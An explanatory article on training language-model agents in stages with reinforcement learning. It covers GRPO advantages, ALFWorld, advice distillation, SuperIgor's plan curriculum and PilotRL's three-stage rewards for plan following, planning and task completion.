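# Training language-model agents in stages: following guidance first, completing tasks second

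## Why an agent might need to learn in stages

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. It reads a description of its situation, writes an action such as a tool call, a click or a text command, reads the result, and writes the next action. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the score depends only on whether the agent finished the task. Some developers first reward the model for using its actions correctly, or for following a plan it has been given, and only later for finishing the task.

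A stage is a period of training with its own reward, data or environment, and it starts from the model that the previous stage produced. Developers make a reward switch between stages by dropping, adding or reweighting parts of the reward. Joint training instead optimises all the rewards together in one stage. The first reason to train in stages is that a weak agent rarely finishes a long task.

### Heating an egg

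Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built a simulated household that an agent operates through text. The agent faces six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and can use eleven kinds of command, including "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". Most commands need arguments. To heat something, for example, the agent must name both the object and the appliance. The commands, with their required formats and arguments, make up the agent's action space. When a command fails, the environment replies "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell from the reply whether it named the wrong object or wrote an ungrammatical command.

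One ALFWorld task is to "heat some egg and put it in countertop". *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) includes a full transcript of a trained 7-billion-parameter model doing this in ten actions. The agent went to the fridge, opened it and found no egg, then tried one countertop and a second, where it took an egg. It went to the microwave, opened it, heated the egg, returned to the first countertop and put the egg down. At every turn, the prompt listed the available actions, and the model had to write out its reasoning and then one of those actions between a pair of tags. A complete attempt like this, sampled from the model during training, is called a rollout.

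Three kinds of reward could apply to it. An outcome reward depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the whole task. In this set-up it was 10 for success and 0 for failure. A format reward or penalty depends on the form of the output, and here each invalid action reduced the reward by 0.1. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) used the same numbers a year later, so the scheme is fairly standard for this environment. An adherence reward is given for following the current plan or instruction, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, ALFWorld's own scripted expert breaks a heating task into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. If an agent received that list as a plan, an adherence reward would reward it for walking to the microwave at the right moment, even if it never delivered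 the object to its destination.

Guidance-following means acting according to a supplied plan, hint or piece of advice. The more familiar term, instruction-following, usually means satisfying explicit requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit. Benchmarks such as IFEval measure this narrower skill, and a model can be good at either skill without being good at the other.

### What GRPO learns from a group of failures

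Most of the systems at issue train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the model produces a group of G rollouts, and each rollout i receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

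The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 heats the egg and delivers it, for a reward of 1, while the other fifteen get 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. The update therefore strongly reinforces the one successful rollout, even if it succeeded by luck.

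In the original work on single-turn mathematics, a rollout is one answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, applied the formula to whole multi-turn interactions, giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. This is crude because, when the agent succeeds at the egg task, the wasted trip to the fridge gets as much credit as the heating.

If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. (The original algorithm also has a term that keeps the model near a reference copy, but that term carries no information about the task.) *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group of eight. Four attempts used their whole response budget without ever calling the code interpreter, a fifth stopped after one failed call, and three ran the interpreter up to the turn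 limit and ended with a faulty program. A human tutor would find plenty to correct in these attempts, but GRPO's gradient was exactly zero because all eight had the same reward.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds are equally uninformative. When the loss is averaged over all rollouts, both kinds of group also shrink the gradient from the rest of the batch, because they contribute nothing to it but still count in the denominator. In the agent runs in *Selective Rollout* (2026), rollouts with zero advantage made up about 40% of the batch. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated negatively with test performance (r = −0.86), but this correlation was measured across training checkpoints, so the failures may be a symptom of a weak model rather than a cause of slow learning.

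A group of runs that all fail the task can still teach the action format, though not how to complete the task, and staged training deliberately uses this. If eight runs of the egg task fail, one of them contains a single invalid action, and the penalty counts toward the total reward, then seven runs score 0 and one scores −0.1. GRPO divides by the group's very small standard deviation, so the run with the invalid action gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get +0.38. These are the same advantages GRPO would assign if seven runs had succeeded and one had failed.

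### Ten steps, sixteen rollouts

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and any error causes the task to fail. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, and a group of 16 rollouts contains no success with probability $(1-p^{10})^{16}$.

| Accuracy per step | Task success | Average successes in 16 rollouts | Groups with no success |
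|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.6 | 0.1% |

When the agent's accuracy is 0.6 per step, about nine groups in ten are wasted because they don't mix successes with failures, so GRPO has nothing to compare. At 0.9, almost every group has that mix. Raising single-step accuracy by half therefore increases the share of usable groups about elevenfold.

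Sampling more rollouts can get around this, but it takes a lot of compute. If the agent has a 0.6 chance of getting each step right, 68% of groups would still contain no success with 64 rollouts per task, the number *DeepSeekMath* used. A group would need about 115 rollouts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

A reward that counts correct steps, by contrast, provides a training signal from the first update. With a 0.6 chance of getting each step right, a rollout averages six correct steps out of ten, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 16 rollouts almost never all get the same score. If training on this reward raises step accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, the outcome reward then becomes usable. This is the central argument for rewarding correct actions or adherence to a plan first.

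### Where the independence assumption breaks

The $p^{10}$ model is a simplification, and people who use it generally say so. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states its two assumptions, that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that there is no self-correction, then shows that real models violate them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model, not an empirical law.

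The egg transcript shows that not every error is fatal. Three of the agent's ten actions were spent on places that had no egg, but it kept looking, and the environment allowed 50 steps. Recovering from such errors raises the success rate above $p^{10}$, but agents often fail to recover. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to mark errors in the runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent on two tool-use benchmarks. The agent later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any.

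Errors also cluster. In software-engineering runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Some of that gap must come from hard tasks having many errors throughout. But Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause later errors by planting them in a model's own history on a simple running-sum task. The model's accuracy on later turns fell as the planted error rate rose, though models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. For a given average accuracy, clustering changes the calculation by concentrating mistakes in fewer runs, which leaves more runs without errors, but it also makes a run that has gone wrong harder to rescue.

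The independent model sometimes greatly underestimates how often agents succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) combined 20 subtasks into chains and also had agents attempt each subtask separately. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted that 41.4% of the chains would pass, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap arose because the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks. The rest seems to arise because agents that can handle the start of a given workflow tend to handle the remainder too.

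For GRPO, the most damaging simplification may be the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, with 16 attempts per group. Every attempt failed in 43% of groups at the first measurement and in 23% at the end. Yet the untrained model already solved 38% of the evaluation tasks. If it had a 38% chance on every task, all 16 attempts would fail in only about one group in 2,000. The failures were evidently concentrated on tasks that the model almost never solved.

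Some of those tasks need only more attempts. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), 112 tasks had failed all four initial trials. With 16 rollouts each, 70 of them produced a mixture of successes and failures, and the other 42 did not. An early stage can help most with tasks like those 42, if the failures share a cause the stage can remove, such as never producing a valid "heat" command. If the agent fails because it misunderstands the goal, practice with commands will not help. The 91% in the table therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast for any real system.

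### Easier tasks, nearer starts or a different reward

Curriculum learning, which trains a model on manageable problems first, is much older than language-model agents. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sorts the methods by whether the tasks, the starting point or the reward changes over time.

Changing the tasks means putting easier ones first. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. Their tasks included Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learns arithmetic on puzzles with two numbers before it moves on to puzzles with six, which require search and backtracking. The reward stays the same throughout. The researchers shifted the mixture gradually, because a rigid sequence can make a model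 worse at the early tasks while it adapts to the later ones, and a model that practises too long on trivial puzzles picks up shortcuts.

Starting the agent closer to the goal keeps the task the same but leaves fewer steps to complete. For the egg task, training would begin with the agent at the countertop, holding the hot egg, and then move the start back toward the fridge. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in ALFWorld in *Depth Before Breadth*. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 90.1% success, compared with 72.8% for plain GRPO, but the GRPO figure comes from earlier work and part of the gain comes from a finer way of assigning credit. Kim and colleagues ran their own GRPO baseline and found smaller improvements from starting near the end: 59.0% compared with 52.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 55.0% compared with 54.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both methods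 need a successful example of each training task and an environment that can resume partway through.

The subject here is changing the reward while keeping the tasks and the starting point the same. In most of the survey's examples, the reward goes from dense to sparse. For instance, a coding model first earns credit for each unit test it passes, and later only for passing all of them. The early reward in that case measures partial progress toward the same goal. PilotRL instead begins with an adherence reward, which gives the model credit for following a plan. This reward differs more from the final goal, since an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly and still fail the task.

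### The usual first stage

Most pipelines already have a first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. In the egg example, these would be transcripts of successful runs. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO only after such a stage. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of the all-failure group because it doesn't require the model to succeed first.

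Imitation learning needs demonstrations, which mostly cover situations that a competent agent gets into. In the original ALFWorld experiments, Shridhar and colleagues trained two identical agents, one on a fixed set of expert runs and the other by letting it act in the environment while the expert supplied the right action. On household tasks in familiar rooms, the first succeeded 6% of the time and the second 19%. Those were small models from before the current generation, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact numbers. A first stage of reinforcement learning also trains the agent on its own attempts, including its mistakes, but it requires a reliable way to check each action or each step of the plan.

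Any first stage has to make the agent capable enough that sampling sometimes produces a success. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows this in a web agent that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. GRPO added nothing on tasks the agent had mastered. On ten tasks where random sampling already succeeded more often than the agent's single most likely answer, the best configuration raised success from 20% to 42%. This supports the idea that GRPO mainly helps a model succeed more often on tasks it can already sometimes complete. Parashar and colleagues are more optimistic about a curriculum, because their models solved problems that the original models missed even when allowed many tries.

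### Three claims to test

The first claim is that learning to follow guidance makes it possible for the agent to learn to complete tasks later. Testing this requires comparing staged training with training on outcome reward from the start, using the same total amount of training for both. Otherwise, the agent trained in two stages will often do better just because it trained longer.

The arithmetic above shows why a reward for correct steps is useful while successes are rare, but it does not establish the stronger claim that training in stages beats joint training. A step reward would break the ties in an all-failure group just as well if the outcome reward were present from the beginning. The order is justified only if something else is also true, for instance that the two rewards conflict when combined, or that the step reward becomes a distraction once the agent is competent. How abruptly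 to drop the step reward is a separate question.

Finally, the early skill has to last through the second stage. Forgetting, a decline in an earlier skill caused by later training, can be expected here because the second stage rewards only the outcome. An agent that ignores its plan and still delivers a hot egg earns full reward, so the reward does nothing to maintain the habit of following the plan. Detecting forgetting requires measuring the first skill before and after the second stage, and many papers do not report both measurements. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use small or mid-sized open models, so they provide less evidence about the largest systems.

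One of the second and third claims can hold without the other, as a side experiment in *DeepSeekMath* illustrates. The experiment used ordinary next-token training, without rewards, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model scored 21.9% on a test of school mathematics when trained on code and then on mathematics, compared with 17.6% when trained on both mixed together. But its score on a coding test fell from 40.0% after the code stage to 17.0% after the mathematics stage, while mixed training ended at 39.4%.

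## Learning to understand advice before using it: teachable agents and SuperIgor

The idea of teaching an agent to follow guidance before using guidance to teach it tasks is older than language-model agents. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* for small neural networks that moved through simulated rooms and mazes. Those networks had to learn what "left" meant from scratch, whereas a language model starts with much of that knowledge, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the design separates learning to follow advice and learning to do the task into two phases, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

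### A coach who leaves after training

A reward scores the move an agent has just made but can't show the agent that a different move would have been better. Watkins and colleagues added a coach to supply that information, in a model they call a coaching-augmented Markov decision process. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a task $\tau$, observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. A coaching function also gives it advice $c$ about what to do next. If the task is to put a yellow ball in a green box, the advice might be "move left", the coordinates of a nearby square, or "pick up the yellow ball". The agent may use this advice during training, but the final policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \tau)$, has to choose actions from the state and the task alone.

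Training starts with a grounding phase, in which the agent learns what the advice means. Reinforcement learning produces a surrogate policy $q(a \mid s, \tau, c)$, which does take advice as an input, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, c_t)\right].$$

Because $r$ depends on the advice, it is an adherence reward. Going north when told to is much easier than solving a maze, so the agent gets useful feedback early.

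In the improvement phase, the coach guides $q$ through a new task and the system records what happens. It then drops the advice from the record and trains $\pi$ to imitate the actions:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \tau)\right].$$

Watkins and colleagues call this advice distillation. The policy $\pi$ learns to take, without advice, the actions that $q$ took under instruction. In the last phase, evaluation, $\pi$ acts with no coach.

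Adherence was unusually easy to reward in the maze experiments because a single route-planning program both generated the advice and determined the reward. The agent earned the reward for reaching the next point on the best route, so following good advice almost always moved it toward the goal. Following a plan written by a language model doesn't guarantee such progress.

Coaching in real time is tiring, so the researchers also tried giving advice afterwards. The agent $\pi$ acts by itself, badly at first, and the coach later adds advice at several points in a recording of its actions. The surrogate $q$ then infers which action the advice called for in each state, and $\pi$ is trained to imitate those actions. This method did at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in the grid world.

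### Using simple advice to teach harder advice

Coaches would rather say "open the blue door" than dictate every step, but agents find it harder to learn to follow such abstract advice by trial and error. When Watkins and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot the coordinates of its next waypoint, it barely learned to use them through reinforcement learning. The agents learned far more easily from a waypoint's position relative to themselves than from its absolute position, even though they could have computed one from the other by subtraction.

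The researchers solved this by using reinforcement learning only for the easiest form of advice. Once an agent could follow that advice, the coach used it to guide the agent through training tasks. The system recorded the simple advice at each moment, along with the abstract advice that would have applied. A second policy then learned by imitation to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone. This worked even for some forms of advice that agents had failed to learn at all through reinforcement learning. The method is the same as advice distillation, except that the new policy receives abstract advice instead of none.

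### How much supervision the coaching saved

Watkins and colleagues tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world of doors, keys and coloured objects, and in two mazes, one for a simple moving point and one for the four-legged robot. In one of the new tasks, the agent had to open a locked door, which it had never encountered during grounding. Advice still helped because it concerned only the immediate step, so an agent that could follow "pick up the key" did not need to understand locks.

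The researchers measured a supervisor's effort in "advice units", counting each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one unit. In the point maze, the best form of advice needed about one-eighth as many units as imitating demonstrations, and less than one-twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with a reward at every step. These figures include the units used for grounding. The savings made up for those units after four new mazes, though this might take many more with the robot.

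The comparison with reinforcement learning depends heavily on how units are counted. It assumes that a person supplies every reward, as Watkins and colleagues acknowledge, but a programmed reward takes almost no human effort to repeat. Reinforcement learning also eventually did better in two of the robot mazes, where it was nearly perfect after a million units while the coached agent had levelled off at a lower success rate. In BabyAI, about half of the policies for abstract advice did poorly on the new tasks until the researchers trained them further. In one task, abstract advice saved no effort compared with demonstrations.

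An experiment with human coaches gave mixed results. Thirty minutes of coaching brought the robot to about the level of an agent trained by reinforcement learning with 3,000 more advice units. In BabyAI, coaching did slightly worse on average than 30 minutes of demonstrations. Each condition had only two or three trials, and all the coaches were researchers at Berkeley.

None of these experiments compares training in phases with joint training, in which one policy would learn to follow advice and to act alone at the same time. They provide evidence that advice can serve as a source of supervision, but they do not show whether the order of training matters.

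### SuperIgor's planner and player

SuperIgor never withdraws its agent's guidance. The system, described in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), pairs a 14-billion-parameter language model, which writes plans, with a much smaller network that plays a game by following them. (PilotRL, by contrast, uses one model as both planner and executor.) The smaller network sees an image of the game and one step of the plan, but never the original instruction. To mark a step complete, it chooses a special DONE action and then receives the next step.

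The game comes from CrafText, a two-dimensional world resembling Minecraft. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) paired each written instruction with a program that checks whether the player has carried it out. Many goals have prerequisites. To place a stone, for instance, the player has to collect wood, build a crafting table, make a pickaxe and mine the stone.

The planner first builds a shared list of subtasks from the training instructions, so that fewer subtasks appear under several names. The system then queries the planner repeatedly about which subtasks each one requires and keeps the links that come up consistently. It uses the resulting graph of prerequisites to turn "craft a stone pickaxe" into an ordered plan. Since the planner can be wrong about the game's rules, it produces several plans for each instruction, up to 20 in some cases.

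The player gets no reward for completing an individual step. Its reward comes only when it has carried out the whole instruction, so SuperIgor has no separate adherence reward. Instead, a curriculum begins with plans that contain a single subtask, where following the plan and finishing the task are the same thing. For each subtask $s$, the system tracks

$$SR(s) = \frac{\text{successful episodes containing } s}{\text{all episodes containing } s}.$$

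A subtask counts as mastered once this reaches 70%. The player then trains on every plan that has at most one unmastered subtask. In ablations, 70% worked better than lower or higher thresholds.

This helps for the same reason that higher accuracy per step helped in the ten-step example. A beginner that completes each of four subtasks with probability 5%, independently of the others, finishes the plan about six times in a million. If its probability on three of them has already risen to 70%, with the fourth still at 5%, it finishes about once in 58 attempts. The reward stays the same throughout, and only the tasks change. SuperIgor therefore belongs with the easy-to-hard curricula more than with methods that switch rewards, even though the skill it builds is following a plan.

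### How the player trains the planner

After 2.5 billion game steps of training, the player attempts each candidate plan in many randomly generated worlds. For each instruction, plans with higher success rates become preferred examples and plans with lower rates become rejected ones. The planner then trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. In the next cycle, the system ranks the plans by the probability the updated planner assigns them, and the player practises only the top group.

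This feedback favours plans that the current player can learn from, which may not be the best plans for a more skilled player. Volovikova and colleagues treat that as useful, because it steers early training toward plans that produce some success. The feedback could also rule out a sound plan only because the player hasn't yet learned one of its steps.

The researchers tested the system on more than 900 instructions. To pass, the player had to do everything an instruction asked, trigger no extra achievements and then choose DONE. Under looser scoring, a player that collected and crafted everything it could would satisfy many instructions without reading any of them.

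After two cycles, SuperIgor succeeded on 43% of single-goal instructions, compared with 10% to 19% for agents that received the instruction directly and 56% to 65% for an agent trained on human-written plans. On instructions that combined several goals, the success rates were 21% for SuperIgor, 8% for agents that received the instruction directly and 43% for the agent trained on human-written plans.

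SuperIgor scored 20% on the reworded combined instructions, almost the same as on the originals. In the earlier benchmark experiments, rewording the instructions lowered the score of an agent following GPT-4's plans from 45% to 35%, but that of an agent reading the instructions directly only from 40% to 36%. SuperIgor's shared list of subtasks may explain the improvement, since it makes differently worded requests more likely to produce the same plan. The two studies used different instructions and scoring rules, though.

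On new combinations of familiar goals, SuperIgor scored between 12% and 17%, while the agent trained on human-written plans scored 22%. Volovikova and colleagues argue that SuperIgor still generalised better, because the other agent's score had fallen by about half, from 43%. But SuperIgor started from a lower score, so it had less room to drop.

### What happens without the curriculum

The most direct evidence for the curriculum comes from two agents trained on the same human-written plans. In 10 billion steps, the agent with the curriculum mastered 14 subtasks, while the agent without it mastered five. Plan quality can't explain the difference, but the measure may exaggerate it. If the formula above was applied to each agent's own training episodes, a long plan that failed at the last step would count against every subtask in it, including those the agent had completed. This would affect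 the agent without the curriculum more, because it faced long plans from the start.

A second set of experiments avoids most of this problem by measuring success on single-goal instructions. Volovikova and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Set-up | Success after cycle 1 | Success after cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35% | 45% |
| No DPO for the planner | 34% | 39% |
| No initial supervised fine-tuning of the planner | 25% | 13% |
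| No curriculum | 8% | not reported |
| No prerequisite graph | 6% | not reported |

The curriculum and the prerequisite graph each seem nearly useless without the other. A curriculum that adds one subtask at a time needs plans that list the intermediate subtasks, and some language models couldn't supply a usable list. One version of Mistral, for example, listed dozens of redundant subtasks, which gave the player more goals to learn than the original instructions did.

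Feedback from the player had a smaller effect, and the researchers tested whether extra training could explain it. With a fixed planner, success on combined goals levelled off at about 30%, even after they tripled the player's training to 15 billion steps. When both systems trained for 5 billion steps, the full system scored 36% on combined goals and 17% on new combinations, compared with 30% and 11% for the fixed planner. Discarding the plans that performed worst raised the training score to 34% but left the score on new combinations at 10%. The full system's 36% is well above its 21% in the main comparison, so the figures are only comparable within each experiment.

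### Temporary aids and permanent channels

Watkins and colleagues use advice as a temporary aid. Their final policy takes no advice as input, so it needs to retain the behaviour learned with the coach's help but not the ability to follow advice. SuperIgor's player, in contrast, always relies on a plan. If it stopped following the plan, it would have no way to determine what to do, so it must retain the ability to follow plans even as the planner changes them. SuperIgor's curriculum protects that ability to some extent, because plans made entirely of mastered subtasks stay in the training set.

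Watkins and colleagues also tried keeping the advice channel, with an additional policy that learned to generate the advice after the coach had left. In simple mazes, this did about as well as removing the advice, but with more complex advice, such as subgoals, the generator was not accurate enough to be useful.

Language-model researchers now face the same choice with "skills", short written strategies that a system inserts into an agent's prompt. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) measures an agent's dependence on skills as its success rate with them minus its success rate without them. Developers want this gap to shrink to zero if the skills are a temporary aid, but if the guidance is meant to be permanent, a gap of zero may mean the agent has stopped using it.

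Even when an aid is temporary, a small gap between a model's scores with and without it can mean either that the model hasn't learned to use the aid or that it no longer needs it. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld while cutting the number of skill files in its prompt from six to three to none. The gap was small at first because the model had not learned to use the skills. It grew as the model learned, then shrank as the files were removed and the model managed without them. The final model scored 87.9% without skills and 86.3% with them. Models that kept the full set throughout training lost 12 to 13 points when the researchers took it away, so an agent can become good at following guidance without absorbing what it teaches.

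Lin and colleagues argue that GRPO can make this worse when it scores guided and unguided attempts together. Suppose all four guided attempts succeed, but only one of four unguided attempts does. The unguided success gets an advantage of about +0.8 when all eight attempts are scored as one group, and +1.7 when it is scored only against the other unguided attempts. Their method adds this separate comparison and a further bonus for unguided attempts while the skills still help. It reached 90.6% on ALFWorld without skills in the prompt. However, the Group-in-Group algorithm reached 90.8% without using skills at any point, and the best system that kept its skills reached 97.5%.

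*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to advice distillation. Its 7-billion-parameter model writes skills from its own successes and attempts tasks with and without them. Where the skills improved the result, the model learns to reproduce the guided actions without the skills in its prompt. This raised the Group-in-Group algorithm's success rate from 90.8% to 93.0% on ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 81.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

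The order used by Watkins and colleagues did worse than joint training in the one language-model study here that compared them. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, gave models of up to 8 billion parameters hints taken from a stronger model's successful runs. The models often had to learn how to use the hints before benefiting from them, which is the usual argument for a grounding phase. Yet in early experiments, training a hinted policy first and distilling it afterwards worked worse than training the hinted and unhinted policies together in one model. The researchers point out that sequential training requires choosing when to stop the first stage, and that the unhinted policy then learns from actions it might never have taken itself.

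They also found that in one case the agent learned to ignore its hints. When the hints listed only the names of the tools to call, and training rewarded only the hinted policy, the hinted policy soon behaved almost identically to the unhinted one. The agent ended up doing worse than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. As in the egg example, rewarding the outcome did not directly encourage the agent to keep using the guidance.

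## PilotRL: following a plan, then writing one, then finishing the task

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in three stages. Only the first stage rewards the agent for following a plan, which gives it a direct reason to use its guidance. In the second, the agent writes its own plans and earns a reward for their quality. In the third, it earns a reward only for finishing the task and formatting its output correctly. The researchers also trained some models on all the rewards at once and others with the first two stages swapped, so their experiments test the effect of training order more directly than the coaching experiments did.

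### One model that plans and acts

Many language-model agents use ReAct, a format in which the model writes a short thought about its next action and then takes it. Lu and colleagues argue that this leaves the agent without an overview of a long task. Their alternative, AdaPlan, gives one model two roles. As the global planner, the model writes a list of steps for the whole task. As the executor, it uses that list and the history of actions and observations to choose the next action.

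The planner revises its list after every action. If the plan before turn $t$ was $P_{t-1} = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, the plan after it is

$$P_t = (s_1, \dots, s_t,\; s'_{t+1}, \dots, s'_m), \qquad s'_i \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid G, C_t, P_{t-1}, i).$$

Here $G$ is the task, $C_t$ is the history up to and including turn $t$, and $\pi$ is the model in its planning role. The model keeps the steps up to the current turn and may rewrite all the later ones. In the egg task, the first plan might be to go to the fridge, take the egg, heat it and put it on the countertop. If there is no egg in the fridge, the planner keeps step 1 and changes step 2 to searching the countertops. If the executor departs from the plan, the planner can rewrite the remaining steps to fit the agent's new situation.

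An example from BabyAI, the grid world that Watkins and colleagues also used, shows how a plan can help. The goal was a red ball four squares ahead and three to the right. A ReAct agent turned right, lost sight of the ball, walked past its column and wandered for more than a dozen actions. The AdaPlan agent first wrote a plan to turn right, move forward three times, turn left and go to the ball, then carried it out in six actions. The plan served as a memory of where the ball was. The researchers chose this pair of runs as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often plans help.

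### The reward in each stage

In Stage 1, the agent must carry out plans written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model. At each turn, DeepSeek-V3 generates several candidate plans and selects one for correctness, executability and format. The agent's reward is the sum of three normalised components.

The format component is 1 if the output is an optional thought followed by an action, as required, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-V3 judges adherence by comparing the agent's action with the current step of the plan. It gives 2 for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance (for example, using only one of several tools the plan called for) and 0 for ignoring or contradicting the plan. For the end-to-end component, DeepSeek-V3 scores the whole attempt, giving 2 if the agent completed the task efficiently, 1 if it did so with detours and 0 if it failed.

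The end-to-end component is an outcome reward, so PilotRL rewards task completion from the first update. The adherence reward starts alongside it and is later removed. PilotRL therefore fits the description "guidance first, tasks second" less closely than its stage names suggest.

In Stage 2 the agent writes the plans, again by generating candidates and choosing among them. A plan-quality component replaces adherence in the reward. The judge marks each plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, executability and standardisation (a consistent format). The definition of executability refers to how closely the executor's actions match the plan, so Stage 2 still rewards adherence to some extent.

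| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (0 or 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Adherence (0 to 2) | yes | no | no |
| Plan quality (3 to 15) | no | yes | no |
| End-to-end performance (0 to 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Author of the plans | DeepSeek-V3 | the agent | the agent |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If each component has a maximum of 1 after normalisation, the outcome makes up a third of the available reward in Stages 1 and 2 and half of it in Stage 3. Its real influence in Stage 3 is larger than half because PilotRL trains with GRPO, which only compares rollouts within a group. Once every rollout in a group has the right format, their rewards can differ only in the outcome component.

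### When the plan is wrong

The adherence and outcome rewards conflict when the plan is bad. Suppose the plan for the egg task leaves out the microwave and sends the agent to the countertop with a cold egg. One agent follows every step and fails, while another ignores the plan, heats the egg and delivers it efficiently. For simplicity, we count the second agent as noncompliant throughout, give both agents full marks for format, and scale every reward component from 0 to 1.

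In Stage 1 the obedient agent scores 1 for format, 1 for adherence and 0 for the outcome, a total of 2. The disobedient one scores 1, 0 and 1, which is also 2. In Stage 3, without the adherence component, the obedient agent scores 1 and the disobedient one still scores 2. The same sums for other kinds of attempt are:

| Attempt | Stage 1 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the plan, succeeds efficiently | 3 | 2 |
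| Obeys, succeeds with detours | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Obeys, fails | 2 | 1 |
| Ignores the plan, succeeds efficiently | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores, succeeds with detours | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ignores, fails | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, half follow the plan and fail, while the other half ignore it and succeed efficiently. In Stage 1 all 16 score 2, so GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. In Stage 3 the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If the rollouts that ignore the plan succeed but take detours, Stage 1 favours the failures, by 2 to 1.5, and Stage 3 reverses the ranking. An agent may therefore have learned in Stage 1 to follow a plan even when it leads to failure, which Stage 3 has to correct.

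How much this matters depends on the quality of the plans. Following a good plan usually leads to success, so both rewards favour the same attempts, and the adherence component provides useful feedback before successes become common. It therefore makes sense to use plans from a stronger model in Stage 1, since a 7-billion-parameter model would presumably write more bad ones.

Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that deviate from a plan and agents that faithfully follow an unsuitable one. Its remedy is to change the software around the model. The model declares one of four kinds of plan, such as a fixed sequence or a search, and a program passes the task to an executor built for that kind. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate to 92%, from 48% with a set-up that wrote a plan and then proceeded in the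 ReAct style. The models still did not reliably choose the best kind of plan for a task. Reliable execution can therefore improve results substantially even when the choice of plan is imperfect. This is consistent with the case for training the executor first, though the experiment did not involve training in stages.

### Three models and six environments

Lu and colleagues trained three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which already had some training in multi-step reasoning. The 5,725 training tasks came from ALFWorld and three other environments. In IQA, the agent moves around a simulated scene to answer a question about it. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items from recipes, and Wordle is a word-guessing game. Each model trained for four epochs (passes through the data), with one in the first stage, two in the second and one in the third. It made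 16 attempts at each task per epoch. Training the Llama model took about 18 hours on 32 GPUs.

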